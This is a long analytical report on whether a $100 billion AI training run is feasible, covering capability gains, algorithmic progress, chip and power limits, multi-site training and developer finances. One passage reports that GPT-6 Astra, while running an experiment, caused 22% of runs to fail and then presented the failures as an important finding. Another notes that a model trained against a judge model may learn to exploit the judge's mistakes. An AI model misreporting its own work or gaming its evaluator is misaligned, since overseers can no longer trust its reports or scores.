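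The step from Grok 4 to the $100 billion cluster is about three-quarters of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on the same measure. The step from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was another 24-fold increase, but Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

Reinforcement learning produced large gains on problems with checkable answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer, it solved 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a trained program to choose among them, it solved 93%. Most of the gain came from the new training, and the rest required much more inference.

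Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected this advantage over pre-training to be temporary. He argued that reasoning still offered easy gains, but that its returns would become "log-linear", as those of pre-training already were, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation would add about the same improvement.

In 2026 developers again released larger models. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space called the first model from OpenAI's Stargate data centres. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*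 attributes the model's gains to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not state how much each contributed.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1, a Mythos-class model for general use, scores 164. Astra leads in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. Differences in training can evidently matter as much as differences in overall ability.

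Claude Fable 5.2, the newest large model, is better than the smaller Opus 5.5 mainly on difficult, complex or long tasks, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, but it is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

### Separating computation from better algorithms

Effective compute is actual computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same loss with half the FLOP doubles a run's effective compute.

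DeepMind, for example, trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues imply that a balanced run could match Gopher's loss with half the computation, so the better balance doubled effective compute without additional chips.

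Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this gain for the whole field in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months, so algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 2.8 a year. Growth in computation contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

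At that rate, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by eight in the roughly two years between Grok 4 and a training run on the scale of the $100 billion cluster. Combined with 24 times the computation, the total gain would be about 190-fold. Given the interval for algorithmic progress alone, the total could range from about 80-fold to 670-fold.

The contributions of computation and algorithms are hard to separate because both improved over the same years, so a statistical fit can easily credit one with gains from the other. An algorithm's value can also depend on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements on small models and could explain less than tenfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The largest part of the gain came from the switch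 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with scale, so much of this algorithmic progress would not have appeared without the growth in computation.

Lourie and colleagues showed that the measured benefit of better data depends on the text used to measure the loss. Training on other models' output makes gains, like costs, hard to attribute to any one model. Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate a group of eight models and kept 83% of the group's advantage, but part of that gain came from the computation spent on the eight.

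Studies can show that computation and algorithms both matter, but not how much each contributed to the progress between two recent models, because developers don't publish how much computation or what methods they used. For a developer with $100 billion, the split matters less than it seems, since finding better algorithms also takes a great deal of computation.

### What models could do in late 2026

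Progress has been fastest in mathematics. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers, and the best models solved less than 2% of them. In 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

AI systems have also proved major conjectures. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer can check every step of the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the 1970s.

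Results on paid work are lower but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as product designs, games and data analyses, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, as Rachyl Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By the middle of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

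Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached about 21% in the same comparison, despite its nearly perfect score in mathematics.

Stricter tests give lower scores. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks. In June 2026 the leading model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable documents. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

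In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's employees and judged the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but an employee who handed in the same work would have had to redo or correct it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart even though it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's style.

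The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI removed one simple task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. A new round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the six models met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

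Whether this counts as general AI depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He wrote that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The definition leaves out work with other people and most complete jobs, so it is easier to meet than one that requires a system to do most of the intellectual work people do.

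### Whether another large step would produce general AI

If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run ten times the size of Grok 4's will come around the end of 2026, and one a hundred times the size in spring 2028. A run on a $100 billion cluster would fall between the two.

The main reason to think such a step would be enough is how quickly earlier weaknesses have disappeared. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would succeed on 90% of the projects by August 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from a few models, and the remaining projects may be harder. But agents were much closer to doing paid work in October 2025 than their 2.5% success rate suggested.

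The gains from different sources also multiply. A larger base model makes reinforcement learning more effective, better algorithms raise the effective compute of both, and greater reliability at each step lets models complete longer tasks. AI agents already speed up AI research, which is why the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that general AI had already arrived.

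In 2022, Barak guessed that a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs, if scale were all that mattered. A balanced model from the $100 billion cluster would have about 12 trillion parameters. Barak estimated that training a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost $50 billion, many times the amortised cost of such a run today. He also thought that nobody might ever build a system that cost more than $100 billion to train.

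But Barak did not think scale would be enough. He noted that performance often rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so a developer who has built the equivalent of a sixth-grader might get a seventh-grader the following year rather than an Einstein. He also expected developers to need new ideas for long-term memory, cheaper training, new sources of data and long interactions. Reasoning models have since brought considerable progress on long interactions.

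One serious objection is that good text becomes scarce when training uses about a hundred times Grok 4's computation. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning can replace some of that text, but both work best where a program can check the answer. This explains why models can prove famous conjectures and still design poor charts, since the quality of a chart, like that of a research plan, is a matter of judgement. Developers can train a second model to do the judging, but the first may then learn to exploit its mistakes.

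The second objection is that size alone does not seem to explain the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. If it did, the models should rank similarly in mathematics and in paid work. The rankings differ, however, and Fable 5.2's success rate on freelance projects is about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. The choice of training tasks or the software around the model probably accounts for much of the difference. That is encouraging for developers, who can improve both, but it weakens the argument for spending the money on size.

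Learning on the job may be the hardest problem. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can't remember last month's mistakes as an employee would, except through notes or other text it is given. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence that they learn from experience, although the benchmark uses a single game and the result predates the autumn's models. A larger pre-training run does not obviously address the problem, but better memory or a way to update the parameters during use might.

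The two views imply different results for the next two years. If scale is enough, the larger models of 2027 should start to improve with practice on EBR-bench without any special method, and they should meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on one kind of task after another, including design and planning. If scale is not enough, models should keep improving at mathematics and coding but lag behind on work without checkable answers, and they should gain little from practice until somebody finds a new method.

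The evidence so far suggests that another tenfold increase in computation would bring large gains, but it does not show that scale alone will close the remaining gaps in capability. A developer that expected to need a new method would spend more of its $100 billion on experiments and less on one very large training run.

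## Whether enough chips and electricity exist

The world's factories make enough AI chips each year for several $100 billion clusters. Electricity is the tighter limit. A cluster of that price, proportioned like Amazon's New Carlisle campus, would draw about 2.6 gigawatts for its computing equipment and roughly 3 gigawatts in total. No single site can supply that much today. The site closest to doing so is under construction and should reach full size in 2028. Until then, a developer would have to spread the cluster over several sites.

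### Chip production

An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The logic dies do the arithmetic. HBM is a stack of memory chips that stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it also does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Because each chip needs all three parts, a shortage of any one delays finished chips.

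Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A chip designer that needed more logic could outbid phone makers for it. Packaging and HBM had almost no other customers, so making more AI chips required new production lines for these.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later. This eased the shortage, and memory became the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively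 sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. Advanced logic may become scarce too, because Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of that capacity.

Despite these shortages, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales in July 2026.

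According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Buyers therefore added about 13 million that year, and would add another 33 million in 2026 if annual purchases grew 2.5-fold. At New Carlisle's ratio of compute to cost, a $100 billion cluster would have 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the 2026 output. With late-2026 chips, the same money would buy 4.8 million, or 15%. Epoch AI also found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. The buyer's difficulty would be getting chips ahead of customers who ordered earlier.

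A single run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would need a $1.5 trillion cluster to finish in 100 days. At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to cost, that cluster would hold about 30 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of the 2026 output.

### Power at one site

Analysts usually rank data centres by IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. By default, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners to get total power. xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, had about 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026. By late November it had 1,246 megawatts and was the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI.

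| Site | IT power, late 2026 | Planned IT power | Full size expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 megawatts | 1,531 megawatts | 2027 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | 1,925 megawatts | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts | 824 megawatts | Reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 megawatts | 2,263 megawatts | 2028 |

Supplying 2.6 gigawatts of IT power today would require the three largest sites combined. They have different owners and mostly different chips, so in practice nobody could use them as one cluster.

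Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that the Wisconsin site will reach its full size in May 2028, with 4.5 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $85.7 billion. It would draw about 2.7 gigawatts including cooling, slightly short of the 3 gigawatts, but about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Newer chips also deliver more computation per watt. By the Foxconn chairman's figures for Rubin, $100 billion buys only 2.1 gigawatts, which would fit in Wisconsin. The site closely resembles the Stargate supercomputer that The Information described in 2024, because Microsoft is paying for it, OpenAI will probably use it, and it should be complete in 2028 for slightly less than $100 billion. Amodei's forecast of $100 billion clusters in 2027 looks about a year too early, at least for single sites.

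Since mid-2024 the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that trend continued from Colossus 2's present size, a site would reach 2.6 gigawatts earlier, in autumn 2027, but none of the known projects is that far along. Developers have announced much larger campuses. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts since early 2021, the largest of which are multi-gigawatt campuses that would generate their own power off the grid. Many of these are only proposals.

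The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so 3 gigawatts is 0.25% of that. Delivering that much to one place is the difficulty. In 2024, Epoch AI found that new power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years to build, and large transformers could take two years to arrive. At least 27 American power stations exceed 2.5 gigawatts, but long-term contracts already cover much of their output.

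Developers can avoid the wait by building their own gas plants, which take less than two years. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At about $900 per kilowatt, 3 gigawatts of gas plant costs $2.7 billion, less than 3% of the price of the cluster. Capturing the carbon would raise that to $7.5 billion, though nobody has used the technology at this scale. A developer that can afford the chips can afford the power plant, but permits and gas pipelines are harder to speed up with money. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, has named pipelines as a likely obstacle.

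### Construction time

xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Larger sites take longer. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land in February 2025 next to an existing building. The site had 239 megawatts of IT power that October, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June, 16 months after work began.

Fairwater Wisconsin has been slower. Land clearing started in July 2023, and the first building opened in April 2026. Microsoft has since redesigned the rest of the campus, and nine more buildings are due to open together in 2028, almost five years after the start. These nine will account for two-thirds of the site's power, and Epoch AI assumes they take two years to build. If a developer could build as quickly on empty land with power available, a 2.6-gigawatt site begun now would open around the end of 2028. It would open later if the developer still had to arrange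 a power supply.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these delays will slow the growth of training runs. A developer that needs a site in three years has to commit the money before seeing what the next one or two generations of models can do. One of the paper's examples was Hyperion, a Meta campus of over 1.5 gigawatts, then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it in 2028, so large builders have moved faster than the argument assumed. Plans can also shrink. At the end of October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected computing power of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. Before the cut, it had looked like the next site to overtake Colossus 2 by a wide margin.

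### Training one model across several sites

Chips process the training text in batches and change the model's parameters slightly after each one. Developers already divide each batch among thousands of chips and can divide it among sites in the same way. Each site calculates the changes for its share of the batch, and the sites then combine their results over fibre-optic cable.

The time this takes depends on the amount of data and the distance. For sites connected in a ring, Epoch AI used the formula

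*time per exchange = (2 × parameters × 8 bits) ÷ bandwidth + 2 × delay around the ring*

A balanced run on the $100 billion cluster would train a model with 12 trillion parameters on 169 trillion tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have reached, the run would need 2.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would leave 3.1 seconds for each update. A ring connecting the main American data centres might be 11,000 kilometres long, and a signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel around it. A 2024 network switch could carry 51.2 trillion bits a second. With one switch on each link, the data exchange for each update would take 3.9 seconds, longer than the time available. It would take 0.6 seconds with eight switches per link and 0.2 seconds with 32. Epoch AI considered 8 to 32 switches per link achievable, and the extra fibre would cost little compared with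 the chips.

There is little practical experience of training one large model across several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centres, but it is unclear how far apart they were. In June 2026 Epoch AI said that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the scale of the largest models. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI works through a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, presumably because a single site is simpler to run.

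Anthropic may be closest to having the necessary hardware. The three Amazon campuses that serve it would together have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's projections for September 2026 and the latest estimate for New Carlisle. That is over two-thirds of a $100 billion cluster at New Carlisle's ratio. So 3 gigawatts spread over several sites is feasible for a leading developer within a year or so, if it is willing to train across those sites, which nobody has publicly demonstrated at that size.

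### How fast and how long a run can go

Adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely. Each batch must wait for the update from the previous one, and within a batch the data must pass through the model's layers one after another, first forwards and then backwards. A layer takes eight matrix multiplications in all. Each needs at least 13.7 microseconds to start the calculation and exchange results among the eight chips of a server, which adds up to 110 microseconds per layer. If many servers have to exchange results, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds.

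Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves the update. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as Epoch AI assumed, the 12-trillion-parameter model would have about 220 layers, and each batch would take at least 0.09 seconds. At that minimum, all 2.8 million batches would take about three days, far less than the planned 100. By the same reasoning, latency becomes a barrier only for runs of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, at least 250 times as large as this one.

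The upper limit on the length of a run is economic, because a developer that starts later gets better chips and methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, a run of *t* years that has to finish by a fixed date gives

*effective compute ∝ t × e^(−gt), where g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4*

Effective compute is largest when the run length *t* is 1/*g*, or 0.72 years. This agrees with Epoch AI's calculation of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). The curve is fairly flat near the maximum. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months uses 2.6 times as many FLOP but gives only 1.4 times the effective compute.

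Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027. After that, larger runs would need proportionally more chips. Faster progress would also lower the limit. If AI agents helped algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the limit would be less than six months.

### The forecast for 2030

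In 2024 Epoch AI put these limits together to estimate the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Bandwidth between sites | 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits a second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
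| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Batches and networks similar to today's | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

According to the forecast, a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power limiting larger runs first and chips second. An amortised cost of $100 billion buys almost exactly this much computation on 2025 hardware. The forecast covered what developers could physically do, not whether they would pay for the cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

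The study based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the study projected that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

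The power capacity of AI data centres has so far grown faster than the study expected. In its central projection, capacity in North America rises from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 gigawatts in 2030, which implies about 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November already had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, although some are outside North America. The largest site has also passed the low end of the study's range for a single campus, four years early.

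Chips are also ahead of schedule. The study allowed for unit production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and for each chip to get 44% faster, which together would increase computing power 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. The actual increase, 2.5-fold, is in the upper half of that range. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. According to the study, if one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, the total would have to reach about 100 million. With 33 million added in 2026, the total would reach 53 million by the end of the year and pass 100 million in 2027.

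Individual projects have sometimes fallen short of forecasts. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicted that OpenAI's Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The site has reached its full planned power with about 302,000 chips, which could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

The evidence on training runs is less clear. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024, it would now be about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was well ahead of that trend in July 2025, but nobody has disclosed a larger run since. A lack of hardware is not the reason, because the whole of Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 20 times as much as Grok 4 took. However, xAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Training computation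 has to grow only threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still found that the trends could feasibly continue until 2030. It listed chip or energy shortages, a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. In a joint paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A nine-month run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would need a cluster of about 14 gigawatts, assuming the cluster costs $38 billion per gigawatt and the hardware lasts four years. That is almost as much as all 99 tracked sites combined have today, so the run would have to be spread over many sites.

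### How leading developers outgrew the chip supply

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A company can grow faster than the supply of chips as long as other users hold most of the chips. Epoch AI called this room for growth "headroom" in May 2026 and asked how long it would last.

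By Epoch AI's median estimates, the leading developers still used well under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The shares below assume that chips take three months to install, which means chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
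| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had 38% of the chips. If installation takes six months, the number of working chips falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The remaining chips ranked posts and advertisements at companies such as Meta, ran models from smaller developers, or did other work for cloud customers.

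A developer can rent some of this capacity, which doesn't require making more chips. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the competition for chips therefore takes place through rental contracts with them.

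Epoch AI illustrated the limit with two firms that together use 20% of the world's computing power. They quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, so after *t* years their share is

*share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ*

The two firms' combined share of the world's AI chips would rise to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 63% after four. It would pass 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year, and less than a year later the two firms would be using every AI chip in the world. The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% at the end of 2025.

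The result is sensitive to the growth rates. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If world capacity kept growing at that rate, the two firms' share of it would rise from 20% to 80% in just over three years if their computing power grew fourfold a year, or in almost ten years if it grew threefold. Spending probably understates the growth of their computing power, since each dollar tends to buy more performance every year. If Google, Meta and xAI also expand faster than the world total, the two firms will run out of room to grow sooner.

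Once it does, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. If a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, the whole industry's spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year for these developers to keep quadrupling their compute annually. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers plausible for 2027, spending would reach almost $20 trillion by 2030. The entire world economy now produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so spending on that scale would be possible only if AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

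AI progress would continue even if computing power grew more slowly. With constant spending, the stock of chips would still grow for years, each new generation would be faster, and developers could keep improving their methods with the chips they had. But a developer could no longer count on each training run being several times larger than the last.

A single $100 billion cluster does not depend on any of this. Even with late-2026 chips, it would hold about 9% of the 53 million H100-equivalents that buyers will have acquired by the end of 2026. A cluster ten times as expensive would hold about 90%.

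## Whether a developer can raise the money

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling shares, with $91.6 billion coming from its first public offering and $26.0 billion from seven technology companies that paid the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Before fees, that is enough to buy a $100 billion cluster outright. However, Anthropic rents nearly all its computing and has promised several times as much to the companies it rents from.

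### How close each reading is

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

Anthropic's future obligations are much larger than either budget. It disclosed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, in amended listing documents filed on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

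About a quarter of the total comes from agreements that can be terminated or have conditions still to meet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that such agreements made up $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in a filing a week earlier. The total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. Press reports from October give lower totals because the first filing left the overall figure blank.

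The hyperscalers spend far more than the developers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their combined capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Other estimates for 2026 are lower. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that analysts expected about $730 billion, up from $485 billion in January, and FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion from the five largest companies, an average of more than $138 billion each. But this money builds data centres for many customers and uses, so it is not one developer's compute budget.

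| What $100 billion pays for | Nearest figure so far | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A programme of several years | $451.6 billion of Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 | Passed |
| One developer's compute for a year | About $50 billion at OpenAI in 2026 | Near, probably 2027 |
| One cluster | $85.7 billion for Microsoft's Wisconsin site, due in 2028 | Near |
| One final training run | About $0.5 billion for Grok 4 | Remote |

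Finishing a $100 billion training run in 100 days would require a cluster costing $1.5 trillion. That is more than Anthropic has promised to pay for all its computing until 2045.

### When a yearly budget reaches $100 billion

Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If spending now runs at *r* billion dollars a year and grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a rate of $100 billion after

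*years = ln(100 ÷ r) ÷ ln g*

For Anthropic, with *r* = 40, that takes eight months at fourfold growth and ten months at threefold. Counting from the middle of the third quarter, the dates are April and June 2027. The spending of a full twelve months takes longer to add up to $100 billion, because the earlier months were cheaper:

*twelve-month total = rate at the end × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g*

At fourfold growth the total is 54% of the final rate, and at threefold growth it is 61%.

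| Developer | Yearly growth | Twelve-month total passes $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threefold | August 2027 |
| OpenAI | Twofold | End of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | September 2027 |
| Anthropic | Threefold | November 2027 |
| Anthropic | Twofold | Middle of 2028 |

R&D alone, at two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, would reach $100 billion about four months later.

Anthropic's contracts lead to nearly the same date without any assumption about growth. Payments under them total $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. If Anthropic got out of every agreement that is not yet firm, and those payments were spread evenly, the average would still be about $89 billion. Anthropic has therefore already signed up for roughly $100 billion a year of compute, provided it can pay.

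### Revenue and share sales

Anthropic's revenue has only recently begun to cover its compute bill. Computing and infrastructure cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025, so investors had to pay more than a third of the bill. In the first half of 2026, these costs fell to 55% of revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

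*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year by August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. OpenAI had tripled its annualised revenue in a year to more than $40 billion, while Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

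Developers sell shares to pay for what revenue does not yet cover. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Investors put more than $90 billion into Anthropic between January and June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

The November offering raised more than Anthropic had planned. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed selling at most 949 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised no more than $74 billion. Investors bought 1,127 million shares at $83, for $93.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders.

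*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The November money brings the total to about $264 billion, nearly four times the payments due in the first year of its commitments.

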